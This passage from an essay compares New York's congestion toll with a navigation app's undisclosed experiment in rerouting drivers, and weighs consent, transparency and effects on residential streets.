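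Residents of the streets that receive diverted traffic can't decline a detour in an app, and a refund to drivers doesn't reach them. Opponents and official planning studies had expected New York's toll to push trucks and other traffic onto highways such as the Cross Bronx Expressway and pollute the air nearby. *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) describes a city health department report that found no such increase in pollution during the first year. This is reassuring about one toll's effect on air quality, but it doesn't cover noise or danger on small streets, and an app can send cars down streets that a truck avoiding Manhattan would never use.

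### Should an app reroute drivers without telling them?

The argument for diverting drivers without telling them is that each loses little and many people benefit. Arora and Kreidieh argue that rerouting helps all road users, including those without the app, and Bayen had called for apps to spread drivers deliberately. Roepel adds that users can still pick any other route on the screen. An app has to rank routes, and its ordinary ranking also shifts traffic onto other people's streets without asking them. A message before each detour would annoy drivers over a few seconds, and some would refuse, which would reduce the gain for everyone.

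The Slovenian magazine Monitor objected that Google was choosing whom to sacrifice. Braess had asked in 1968 whether anyone can be required to accept a long drive to lower the average travel time. Drivers can pick another route, but that means little if they don't know that the first one listed may be slower. The detours in Google's experiment added "a few seconds", but the same method could later impose much longer ones without users noticing that the limit had changed.

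Defenders can answer that Google chose detours of about equal length, so nobody lost much, and that trials need some secrecy because people behave differently when they know about a test. This is a fair defence of a six-month trial but a weaker one of a permanent policy, because Google could publish the rule without announcing each detour. It could state in a notice that the app sometimes lists a route up to a minute slower to relieve congestion, and offer a setting to turn this off. Few people would have a reason to turn off detours that short, so disclosure would preserve most of the time saved. More drivers would opt out of long detours, but they would also discover those for themselves.

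New York's toll had to meet stricter conditions. Drivers know the price, and the MTA must publish an evaluation after the first year and every two years after that, so the public can learn that fewer cars enter and where the money goes. A navigation company that reroutes drivers for the common good could publish the same kind of evaluation, including the average delay for diverted drivers and the extra traffic on each street they were sent to.
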